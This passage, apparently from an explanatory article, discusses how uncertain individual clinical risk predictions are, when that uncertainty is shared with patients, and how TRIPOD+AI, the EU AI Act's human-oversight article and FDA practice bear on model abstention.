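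Riley and colleagues also suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the decision threshold. If 60% is below and 40% above, a doctor might want more information before acting. If the patient's original prediction is below the threshold, this corresponds to a flip rate of 0.40 under bootstrap retraining, so a doctor can use the flip rate in a decision without the model abstaining.

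They recommend disclosing uncertainty to patients when it suits the person, rather than by default. A single risk estimate is already hard to explain, because a 30% risk of death does not tell patients whether they will be among the 30 in 100 who die. An interval around the 30% adds another kind of uncertainty, which may cause anxiety or reduce trust in the doctor. Sharing the interval may also be pointless if only one treatment is available.

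Patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain a prediction was. A member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure had been. They thought an interval around it might have changed the choice of treatment and would have helped the family weigh benefits against side effects. They accepted that some patients would prefer not to be told.

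Good explanations may ease patients' anxiety. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which surgical patients received either a structured explanation of AI-related information or general supportive conversation. Patients who received the explanation were less uncertain about the information and trusted the clinical team more. The explanation told them that such information can be uncertain and that professionals remained responsible. The trial dealt with AI in general, so it does not show how patients would react to an unstable prediction about themselves.

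### What guidance and law ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline on what researchers should report about a prediction model, so it cannot require a model to abstain. Riley and colleagues want papers to report the uncertainty of individual predictions along with the items TRIPOD+AI lists. They also argue that reviewers should treat a model with very uncertain estimates as at high risk of bias, especially if nobody has tested it well on new patients.

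Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people in charge to disregard or override an output and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article lets those people decide whether to set a prediction aside and does not require the system to withhold it.

Shashikumar and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers both false positives and false negatives when it weighs a device's benefits against its risks. Both matter for abstention, which reduced only false positives in Jabbour and colleagues' study. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) infer from recent documents that regulators and professional bodies, including the FDA, expect developers to describe a model's uncertainty and deferral behavior case by case. A requirement to describe deferral would still let developers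 sell a model that always answers.
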